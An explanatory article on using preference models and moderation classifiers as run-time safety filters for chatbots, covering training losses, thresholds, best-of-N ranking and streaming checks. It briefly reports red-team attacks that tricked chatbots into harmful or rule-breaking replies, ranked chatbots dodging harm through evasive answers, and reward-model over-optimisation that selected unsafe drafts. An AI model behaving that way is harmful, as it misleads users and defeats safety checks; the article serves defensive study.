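# Preference models as run-time safety filters for language models

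## What preference models and moderation classifiers are trained to do

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that it scores the preferred responses higher than the rejected ones. They normally use these scores to train the language model. But they can also run the preference model alongside the deployed system as a run-time filter, using its scores to determine whether each response is shown to the user or replaced with a refusal or a better response.

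Developers more often use a moderation classifier, or guard model, as a run-time safety filter. They train it on prompts and responses labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. Preference models and moderation classifiers both typically start as ordinary pretrained language models, and they can take the same input. But a preference model is trained to predict which of two responses people like better, while a moderation classifier is trained to predict whether a single response breaks a rule.

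Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America, and the draft answer is to go to the zoo and steal one. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Llama Guard* to illustrate the moderation classifier of the same name, which they built at Meta. Llama Guard classifies the question and the answer separately. It returns "safe" for the question. For the answer, it returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code for its category "Criminal Planning". A preference model given the same question and answer returns only a number, such as −0.8, which means little unless it is compared with another answer's score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference model scores "are not directly meaningful".

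### Learning from comparisons

One well-documented set of preference data comes from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and saw two possible responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response. The core dataset holds about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers dropped comparisons where the worker's preference was weakest and weighted the rest equally.

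Anthropic's researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did this deliberately, because the method is most attractive where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to write down. However, when the researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, and preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture fixed that, but a low score from a mixed model can mean that a response is dangerous or just unhelpful.

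To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons closely related to chess ratings. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the network reads the whole conversation and produces its single score at the last token (tokens are the word-pieces that language models process). The training loss for a pair is

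loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made.

If the advice to steal a tiger scores −0.8 and a second answer, which explains the legal restrictions on owning big cats, scores 1.2, the gap is 2 and the model gives a probability of about 0.88 that people prefer the second answer. The loss is 0.13 if the crowdworker did prefer it and 2.13 if the worker preferred the theft. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The push on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.12 if the worker preferred the second answer), so pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly contribute little. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 99.2 would have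 given the same probability and loss. Training on pairs therefore leaves undetermined any amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt.

Askell and colleagues note that when the task is to judge correctness, it would be better to predict directly whether each example is correct. They used this pairwise loss anyway because they mainly wanted to rank examples.

Ranking is also what the next stage of training needs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores the finished response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Bai and colleagues used the reward

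total reward = r − λ × KL

where r is the preference score and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The constant λ sets the penalty for moving; they chose 0.001, which they thought probably had little effect. They also say there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, beyond earlier work having done so, and suggest that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs. That remark matters for filtering. The ordinary preference score reflects how often people would choose one response over another, with no extra weight on the rare response that does serious damage.

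### Learning from a written policy

A moderation classifier is trained to apply a policy. Llama Guard's policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It describes what is not allowed in each category, and some of these rules are hard to guess. For example, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, the policy treats a response that doesn't point to suitable health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". A crowdworker choosing by intuition might well prefer such a response.

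Inan and colleagues built the training data from opening prompts in an Anthropic dataset of preferences about harmlessness. They discarded the original responses and had one of Meta's own models write new ones, some complying and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team (people whose job is to attack a system to find its faults) then labelled each prompt and each response, giving 13,997 labelled pairs. Coverage is uneven, with 6,550 responses labelled as safe and 4,292 as criminal planning, but only 96 as suicide and self-harm.

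The classifier is a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on three quarters of these data. Its input contains the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the chatbot's. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as the score. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 for the tiger draft, and the label is "unsafe", the loss is −log(0.9), about 0.11. The loss depends on a single response, and the label marks that response as safe or unsafe, whereas a comparison only ranks one response above another.

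The policy is part of the input, so a user can edit it. To make the model's verdict depend on the categories listed in the policy, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the example's label to "safe".

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third judgement to those on prompts and responses: whether the response refuses. Harm labels can't distinguish a helpful answer from a needless refusal when both are harmless, as when someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The training set has 86,759 items across 13 risk categories. Much of it is synthetic, and the language model GPT-4 checked the labels of the generated responses. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority human label 92% of the time for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. Human annotators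 also agreed with one another least about response harm, which is the judgement an output filter has to make. Some of the errors that any test counts against such a filter are therefore disagreements about the label.

### From a score to a decision

A filter needs a threshold, the score at which it switches from passing a response to blocking it. With a classifier that outputs the probability of "unsafe", the filter blocks above the threshold; with a preference model, it blocks below. Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses, of which 50 are unsafe:

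| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe responses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe responses | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall, the share of unsafe responses that the filter catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of blocked responses that are unsafe, is 40 of 59, or 68%. The false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that the filter blocks, is 19 of 950, or 2%. Each of those 19 is a false refusal. Making the filter stricter can raise recall and the false-positive rate but cannot lower either, so one figure is of little use without the other.

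Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If only 5 in 1,000 responses were unsafe, the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would block 4 of them and about 20 safe ones, so its precision would drop to 17%. Safety benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of unsafe material than ordinary traffic, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use.

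Papers on these classifiers often report F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold (0.73 in the table above). The area under the curve covers all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. On Meta's own test responses, Llama Guard's area was 0.953, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's test set of prompts, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, with 0.856 against 0.847. Each classifier did best on labels made under its own policy, so the large gap on Meta's data probably reflects the difference in policies as much as the quality of the classifiers.

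### Current types of classifier

Guard models now differ mainly in how much computation they do before giving a verdict. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several types, including its own, on the same benchmarks. The models below all have about eight billion parameters.

| How the classifier reaches a verdict | Example | F1 on responses (%) | Time to verdict (ms) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
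| Outputs a label directly | Llama Guard 3 | 65.1 | 29 |
| Outputs a label directly | Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 81.3 | 64 |
| Writes out its reasoning, then a label | GuardReasoner | 81.0 | 792 |
| Outputs a label, then an optional explanation | ThinkGuard | 79.5 | 38 |
| Reasons in internal vectors, without text | REALGUARD | 81.6 | 57 |

Written reasoning performs only slightly better here than the better of the two direct classifiers, and it takes about twelve times as long. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on the policy. Its strict setting counts such content as unsafe, and its loose setting counts it as safe. In the same comparison, the strict setting did better on responses and the loose one did better on prompts, by about seven points, so the benchmarks evidently differ in what they count as unsafe.

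A small moderation classifier can compete with much larger ones. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that produces all its labels in a single pass, without generating text. It had the second-highest average F1 on responses among the open guard models compared, most of which were more than twenty times larger.

Other work aims to let developers change a policy without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy. It has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a developer's policy as input at run time and reason about it before giving a verdict. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*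 (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of items correctly, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 reasoning model. This internal test supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

Models do not always apply the policy they are given. *SingGuard* (2026) tested this with content that is safe by default but forbidden by the supplied policy. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, classified only 38% of this content correctly, compared with 94% of safe content when the policy and the default agreed. The best SingGuard variant, which was trained for this task, classified 57% of the forbidden content correctly.

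### Where the filter sits, and why reuse a preference model

In a deployed system, an input filter can check the user's prompt before the language model runs, and an output filter can check the draft response. If the output filter flags the draft, the system sends a refusal or another response instead. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) describes both filters as a supplement to safety training, since neither changes how the underlying model behaves.

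Large providers tend to chain filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first stage that screens all traffic by reading the language model's internal activations, which takes very little compute. Only exchanges that it flags go on to a stronger classifier that uses more compute. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag triggers this second check rather than a refusal. Over one month of real traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI uses a similar order in domains such as biology and self-harm, with small, high-recall classifiers followed by a reasoning model.

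The idea of using preference models as run-time filters is about as old as preference models for chatbots. Askell and colleagues mentioned in 2021 that such models "can be used as filters", though they were more interested in reinforcement learning. The approach is attractive in practice because a developer who has trained a language model on human feedback usually already has a preference model, trained on tens of thousands of human judgements. But Bai and colleagues' largest preference model had 52 billion parameters, and running it on every response would take much more compute than running an available guard model with 0.3 billion.

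A preference model also scores the response in light of the prompt, and this context can help a filter considerably. When Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. Reading the prompt gives preference models a clear advantage over older moderation tools built for single posts and comments, but much less of one over current guard models, most of which also read it. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) runs both kinds of model on the same prompt and response, with the reward model judging only helpfulness and Llama Guard 2 judging safety.

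The remaining advantage of a preference model is its graded score, which can separate a slightly careless answer from an appalling one and rank two answers that both comply with the policy. A classifier's probability of "unsafe" is not trained to do this. There is some evidence that the score tracks harm even on unfamiliar material. Bai and colleagues scored chatbot replies from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside dataset in which people had marked each reply as harmful or not, and the harmful replies scored significantly lower. However, this difference between the two distributions doesn't give the recall or the false-positive rate at any particular threshold. Some developers have since added safe and unsafe labels to the comparisons to produce what they call cost models, so that zero can serve as the boundary.

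## Choosing among candidates and blocking a single response

A developer can use a preference score at run time either to choose among several responses or to block a single one. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N candidate responses to a prompt, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes this as the most basic kind of inference scaling, which means using more computation at run time to get a better answer. In blocking, the system writes one response and sends a refusal instead if its score is below a threshold.

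Selection only needs the candidates for one prompt to be in the right order. Of the two answers about buying a tiger, the advice to steal one scored −0.8 and the legal explanation scored 1.2. If the preference model had added 5 to both scores, selection would still pick the legal explanation. But a filter with a threshold of zero, which blocks the theft advice at −0.8, would pass it at 4.2. Training on pairs doesn't determine this added amount, so it doesn't supply what blocking needs, a threshold that works across prompts. But selection always returns a candidate, even when all of them are bad.

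### Ranking sixteen drafts

Anthropic tested selection as a safety measure in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which compared four kinds of chatbot, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The third added rejection sampling to the prompted model. It drew 16 responses (the only number tested), ranked them with a preference model of the same size, and showed the two least harmful. The fourth was a prompted model trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the same preference model.

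The system showed two responses so that crowdworkers could pick the more harmful one at each turn, as in Anthropic's preference data. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make the chatbots behave badly in conversations of up to about four turns. The crowdworkers didn't know which chatbot they were talking to. Showing two responses makes this a harder test for the ranked chatbots than ordinary best-of-16, because the attacker sees the second-ranked response as well as the top one. The dataset has 38,961 attacks, about 4,000 of them on ranked chatbots.

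After each conversation, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings showed that the ranked chatbots were the hardest to attack at every size, and that size made no clear difference. The researchers also recorded the preference model's lowest score for any chatbot reply in each conversation. These scores improved with size for the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning but did not change for the ranked ones, and the two types scored the same at 52 billion parameters.

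The preference model's scores are weak evidence that ranking works, since a preference model had already picked the responses for their high scores. The crowdworkers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are noisy. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of conversations with two of the other chatbots, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 between the reviewers and the original attacker, and 0.49 once the ratings were reduced to success or failure. In addition, about 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks. The main results held when the researchers controlled for this and for differences in the workers' skill, so the advantage of ranking is probably real.

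It is less clear how useful ranking was to ordinary users. Ganguli and colleagues say that the chatbots that used ranking tended to avoid harm by being evasive, and evasive answers can score well with a preference model. Ranking also let some bad failures through. In one conversation, the chatbot answered a harmful question at first and only began to object as the requests got worse.

Ranking needs no further training of the language model, but the system must generate 16 drafts at every turn. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training, but the model then needs only one draft per turn. At the largest model size, it reached the same harmlessness score as ranking, which is a good reason to prefer it if a developer can only do one of them.

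### Ranking with a separate check for broken rules

The Sparrow chatbot, which DeepMind also presented in 2022, combined a preference model with something closer to a moderation classifier. According to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amelia Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not using stereotypes and not pretending to be human. Annotators chose the best of several replies, and the team fine-tuned a language model on these choices to predict which reply people would prefer. Annotators also tried to get Sparrow to break a rule, and the team fine-tuned another model on the violations to predict which rule, if any, a reply broke. Both models supplied rewards during training and could also rerank eight candidate replies at run time.

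Reranking needs a single number for each candidate. Suppose a system multiplies two probabilities:

combined score = P(people prefer this reply to a typical one) × P(this reply breaks no rule)

A lively reply that people would probably like but that probably breaks a rule might score 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A duller reply might score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the system shows the duller one, although preference alone would have picked the lively one. Because the score is a product, a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule scores close to zero however much people like it. But the system is still only comparing candidates, so if all eight have only a 5% chance of following all the rules, it shows one of them anyway. A separate rule model scores each reply on its own, so a developer can also set a threshold on that score.

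Google DeepMind (2022) reported that participants could trick Sparrow into breaking the rules 8% of the time, and that its original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* gives 20% for the baseline, or two and a half times as often. The comparison doesn't show how much reranking would achieve by itself, because Sparrow had also been through reinforcement learning with both models and the baseline had not.

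### When every draft is unsafe

Selection can't help if there is nothing good to select. Suppose an attack makes each draft unsafe with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 16 drafts are unsafe is

0.9^16 ≈ 0.185

so even a perfect ranker, which always puts safe drafts above unsafe ones, shows an unsafe response 18.5% of the time. If the system shows the top two, as in Anthropic's experiment, it needs at least two safe drafts to keep both places clean. The probability of getting fewer than two is 0.9^16 + 16 × 0.1 × 0.9^15, or about 51%.

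In this example, drawing 32 drafts lowers the chance that all are unsafe to only 3.4%. But that assumes the 0.9 applies to each prompt, and it could instead be an average over very different prompts. If 80% of the attacker's prompts always produce unsafe drafts and the other 20% do so half the time, the average is still 0.9, but a perfect ranker with 16 drafts now fails 80% of the time, and drawing more makes practically no difference.

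A threshold lets the system show none of the candidates. Consider again the attack where every draft is unsafe with probability 0.9, now with a separate filter that, like the invented one in the previous section, catches 80% of unsafe responses and blocks 2% of safe ones. This example assumes that the ranker is perfect and that the filter's errors on different drafts are independent.

| What the system does | Safe answer shown | Unsafe answer shown | Refusal |
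|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writes one draft and shows it | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Writes one draft and filters it | 9.8% | 18.0% | 72.2% |
| Writes 16 and shows the best | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Writes 16, picks the best, then filters it | 79.8% | 3.7% | 16.5% |
| Writes 16, filters them all, then shows the best that passes | 80.8% | 18.7% | 0.5% |

Blocking alone and ranking alone happen to show users about the same share of unsafe answers here, but ranking shows them far more safe ones. Filtering the top-ranked draft cuts the unsafe share to a fifth, because the filter catches 80% of the cases where every draft was unsafe.

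The order of filtering and ranking matters a lot. When the system filters all 16 drafts before ranking them, each unsafe draft has a chance to pass. If all 16 are unsafe and each independently has a 20% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%, so the filter rarely prevents an unsafe response. The difference between the two orders is probably smaller in practice, because a filter that misjudges one draft is likely to misjudge similar drafts for the same prompt.

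When a developer uses the same preference model to rank drafts and to block low-scoring ones, the order of the two steps doesn't affect the result. If the highest-scoring draft is below the threshold, so are all the others, and if any draft is above it, the system shows a response. A threshold that lets through an acceptable share of single responses will therefore let through a larger share when the system picks the best of 16. The developer should set the threshold using top-ranked responses, and set it again if the number of drafts changes.

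### Filtering and ranking together in recent research

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a research pipeline that filters responses and then ranks them. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for each of 714 prompts from three sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, with a strict threshold of 0.95 on its safety score. A reward model called Beaver then ranked those that passed, and the system gave no answer if none did. The researchers used another classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to judge whether the chosen response was actually unsafe. That classifier also makes mistakes, and they don't treat it as ground truth.

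With a single draft, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 drafts, the share of unsafe picks rose to 13.4%. Choosing at random among the drafts that passed kept the share close to 9.1%, so ranking by the reward model, Beaver, caused the rise. When a different reward model, Skywork, ranked the drafts, with the same drafts and filter, the share fell to 6.8% instead.

Wachi and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of failure. In 1.6% of cases with 256 drafts, unsafe drafts passed the filter and no safe one did, so either reward model had to pick an unsafe one. This is the failure in the worked example, and it was rare because these prompts usually produced some safe drafts. More often, a safe draft passed but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. On these prompts, the quality of the reward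 model mattered more than the supply of safe drafts. With Beaver, choosing from more drafts made the result less safe, which is a form of over-optimisation.

An alternative is to include safety in the ranking itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) scores each candidate with both a reward model and a cost model, so a response with a high estimated cost needs a much higher reward to be chosen. With ten candidates, over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF, an earlier training method. The two approaches also train the language model differently, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone. The paper also notes that when the reward and cost models contain errors, drawing ever more candidates may not lead to the best response.

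### What the extra drafts cost

Best-of-16 selection takes 16 times as much arithmetic to generate responses as producing just one. If the preference model is as large as the language model, as it was in Anthropic's experiment, scoring a response takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating it, so the total is about 32 times that of one unfiltered response. Blocking a single response takes about twice the arithmetic, since it adds one scoring pass. With a much smaller preference model, scoring would add very little in both cases, but selection would still require generating 15 extra responses.

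Generating several drafts increases the delay less than it increases the computation. A provider with enough hardware can generate all the drafts at the same time, and scoring is fast because the preference model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. The user still has to wait for the slowest draft, because the system can't rank them all until every draft is finished.

Writing another draft only when the filter blocks the first takes much less compute than selection. In the previous section's example of ordinary traffic, the filter blocked 59 of 1,000 responses. If each new draft has the same chance of passing, a system that redrafts after every block writes about 1.06 drafts per request on average, compared with 16 for selection.

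But redrawing can be dangerous under attack. In the example where 90% of drafts are unsafe, each draft has an 18% chance of being unsafe and passing the filter, and a 9.8% chance of being safe and passing. A system that refuses after the first block shows an unsafe response 18% of the time. With one redraw, this rises to 31%. If the system redraws until a draft passes, up to a total of 16 drafts, it rises to 64%. A provider that uses redraws to replace false refusals should therefore allow very few of them, or switch to a fixed refusal when the first score is especially bad.

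### Judging a response before it is finished

Chatbots usually show a response word by word as they generate it. If a filter needs the complete text, the provider must either delay the response until the filter has checked it, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the filter rejects it, after the user may already have read it. Best-of-N selection over whole responses requires the delay.

Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, studied classifiers that check a response while the language model is still writing it. Let T be the number of tokens in the response, g the time to write a token and d the time for a check. A filter that waits for the end takes

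total time = T × g + d

before the user can see anything. In their tests with models of seven billion parameters, g averaged 1.25 milliseconds and d averaged 1.22. A response of 400 tokens would therefore keep the user waiting for about half a second. A streaming filter can check each token while the language model writes the next, so text appears almost immediately and runs about one token behind. Larger language models write more slowly, which makes the wait for a complete response longer.

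Li and colleagues also calculate that streaming roughly halves the average time to a verdict if harmful responses are equally likely to be stopped at any point. This saving applies only to responses that the filter stops. The language model still has to finish a harmless response, but the user can start reading it sooner.

A filter trained on complete responses can do much worse on unfinished ones. In one study, researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter classifier on whole responses and then ran it on the growing text after each token. Its macro F1 (the average of its F1 on harmful responses and its F1 on harmless ones) fell from 92.75% to 78.60%. Nearly all of the drop came from false refusals. The share of harmless responses it stopped rose from about 7% to 37%, while the share of harmful responses it caught rose slightly, from 92% to 98%. Smaller models lost between 3 and 10 points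 of macro F1. False refusals may have increased partly because a filter that checks after every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, while one that reads only the finished text has one.

To close the gap, the researchers trained a classifier on labels for individual tokens. These labels are crude: a language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in the harmful sentences as harmful. During training, the model also judged the whole response, and an additional loss term tied the two judgements together:

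consistency loss = −log(1 − h + h × t)

Here h is the probability that the whole response is harmful, and t is the highest probability of harm the model assigns to any single token. If h is 0.9 and t is 0.1, the loss is 1.66, because the model rates the whole response as probably harmful but no token in it as probably harmful. If t rises to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.09.

The seven-billion-parameter classifier then reached a macro F1 of 97.45% on unfinished text, outscoring the one that read whole responses. It was tested on data from the same source as its training data, so it may do less well on other traffic. On average it needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens. A provider can choose how many tokens the classifier must flag before it stops the response. As this number rose to ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, and recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

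These were moderation classifiers, but a plain preference model probably has the same problem, since it learned from finished responses and gives its score at the last token. Its problem may even be worse, because an answer that breaks off halfway is less helpful than a complete one, and a model trained partly on helpfulness could give it a low score for that reason alone. The opposite error is also possible. Li and colleagues describe a response that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it. A preference model that scored only the opening would probably not give it a low score.

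Some reward models score unfinished responses. *Saffron-1* describes process reward models, which developers often use to guide a search at intermediate steps. A system could use such a model to abandon a bad candidate early and save the computation needed to finish it. It would still only need to rank the unfinished candidates to choose among them, but to stop a single response midway, it would need a score threshold that works for every prompt and at every length.

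## Why a preference score has no built-in boundary for "unsafe"

Training on pairs doesn't provide a threshold that works for every prompt, because people normally compare only responses to the same prompt.

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Now take any function f that depends only on the prompt, and define a second preference model with the scores

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

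For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + f(x) − r(x, B) − f(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Both models therefore have the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same training loss on every pair. The amount f(x), called a prompt offset, could be 7 for one prompt and −40 for the next. Training determines the size of the gaps, since doubling every score would change the probabilities, but it doesn't determine where zero falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. The same is true of any other value a developer might pick to mean "unsafe".

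Suppose one user asks how to descale a kettle and another asks how to poison a neighbour. Here are invented scores from two preference models:

| Response | Safe? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kettle: clear instructions | Yes | −2 | 5 |
| Kettle: vague instructions | Yes | −4 | 3 |
| Poison: refusal | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Poison: instructions | No | 0 | 0 |

Model 2 adds 7 to Model 1's scores for the kettle prompt and nothing to its scores for the poison prompt. Both models rank the responses correctly. Both give a probability of 0.88 that people prefer the clear kettle instructions to the vague ones, and 0.95 that they prefer the refusal to the poisoning instructions.

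With Model 2, a filter with a threshold of 1 makes no mistakes, but with Model 1, no threshold works. The threshold must be above 0 to block the poisoning instructions, and the filter then also blocks both kettle answers, because even the clear one scores only −2.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that common benchmarks compare responses only within a prompt, so adding the same offset to every score for that prompt doesn't change the results. A developer therefore can't infer from a preference model's good rankings that a single threshold will work across prompts.

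### A worse answer is not always an unsafe one

Setting a separate threshold for each prompt would remove the problem of offsets, but it might still not separate safe replies from unsafe ones. Suppose a third reply to the poison question refuses but insults the user, and the preference model scores it at −1. This reply is safe but scores below the poisoning instructions, so no threshold works even for this one prompt. A rude, wrong or very short answer can score below a fluent harmful one because people actually dislike it more.

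The training labels don't distinguish a pair of unsafe responses from a pair of harmless ones. If both responses explain how to poison someone, people may prefer the less detailed one even though it is still unsafe, and if both are harmless, the rejected one is harmless too. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that a model trained on such data can learn which response is better but not whether it is acceptable. They note that one preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let annotators mark both responses as invalid, but its creators dropped those examples before training.

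The problem is worse when a single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example that works as follows. People prefer one answer to a reference answer 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness. They prefer another answer 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% of the time on harmlessness. Measured from the reference answer, the Bradley-Terry scores are:

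| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good on both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Very helpful, less harmless | 4.60 | −0.20 | 4.39 |

The sums are equal, so a filter that uses them must treat the two answers alike, even though people find the second answer more harmful than the reference over half the time.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that users' satisfaction can conflict with safety. The researchers trained reward models on about 186,000 user reactions from real chatbot conversations. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request, so the researchers used a language model to find such complaints and corrected the labels on about 572 of them. In test cases where refusing was right, their four-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with this correction and 28.5% without it. Such a large change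 from a few hundred labels suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a preference model treats refusals sensibly without testing it.

### Whether trained models keep their scores comparable

The algebra allows any offset for each prompt, but in a trained network the offsets may not vary much. The network processes every prompt with the same parameters, so it can't store a separate offset for each one. If it has learned what a good answer looks like in general, its scores might be roughly comparable across prompts.

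*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) supports part of this objection. In the paper, a linear model accurately predicted the average reward that a language model would earn on a prompt, before the language model wrote any response. The linear model used an embedding of the prompt, which is a list of numbers that represents its content. Pairwise training does not guarantee that this is possible, and the paper attributes it to the reward model being a fine-tuned pretrained network. The average scores therefore vary in a regular way with the content of the prompt. But a regular offset can still be harmful. If a preference model scored all answers about chemistry 3 points higher, a linear model could learn to predict that too, and a filter would be too lenient about chemistry.

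Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more directly whether scores are comparable across prompts. For six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters, they measured how much of the variation in scores was between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share between prompts was between 34% and 64%. For human ratings of helpfulness on the same prompts, it was about zero. A large part of the variation in the models' scores therefore reflected something about the prompts that the human ratings did not.

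The scores still carried useful information across prompts. On the related HelpSteer dataset, the researchers pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. People had rated these responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Most of the shortfall from the best selection came from comparing responses across prompts. Changing how many responses were kept from each prompt, while leaving the order within each prompt alone, could have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts could then have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points.

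The most relevant test for a filter is whether a threshold chosen on one set of prompts works on another. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 responses might have been better, so this doesn't prove that the threshold failed. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead chose a threshold to limit the share of poorly rated responses, that share changed by less than five percentage points for four of the models. But a provider couldn't have predicted from HelpSteer how much of HelpSteer2 the filter would block.

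They also trained otherwise matched models with and without a loss term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without this term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. But the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower, so better ranking within prompts evidently doesn't guarantee better filtering across them.

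Peng and colleagues tested several Bradley-Terry models on 948 responses from different conversations, measuring how often a response that a user had accepted scored higher than one that a user had rejected. This test is about halfway between a ranking test and a filtering test. The Bradley-Terry models did clearly worse than WildReward, which learned from graded satisfaction labels instead of pairs, but WildReward had an advantage because the test came from the same source as its training data.

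The objection is partly right, because trained models don't assign offsets at random and their raw scores are somewhat useful for comparing prompts. But these studies measured helpfulness or satisfaction, so they don't show how many unsafe responses a single threshold would catch.

### A threshold chosen by eye

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, used thresholds on a preference score to evaluate OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. The scores came from an OpenAssistant reward model and typically ranged from −10 to 3. Pant counted a response as harmful if it scored below −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2. Pant chose these thresholds by inspecting samples, in which harmful responses scored below −4 and benign ones mostly scored between −2 and 1.

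To measure harmlessness, Pant randomly chose 50 prompts that contained the words "kill", "murder" or "rape". By this measure, 42% of the original model's responses were harmless, compared with 48%, 36% and 44% for three further-trained versions. The best and worst results differ by only six responses out of 50. The original model's average score on the harmful prompts was −3.60, close to the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could easily have changed the results.

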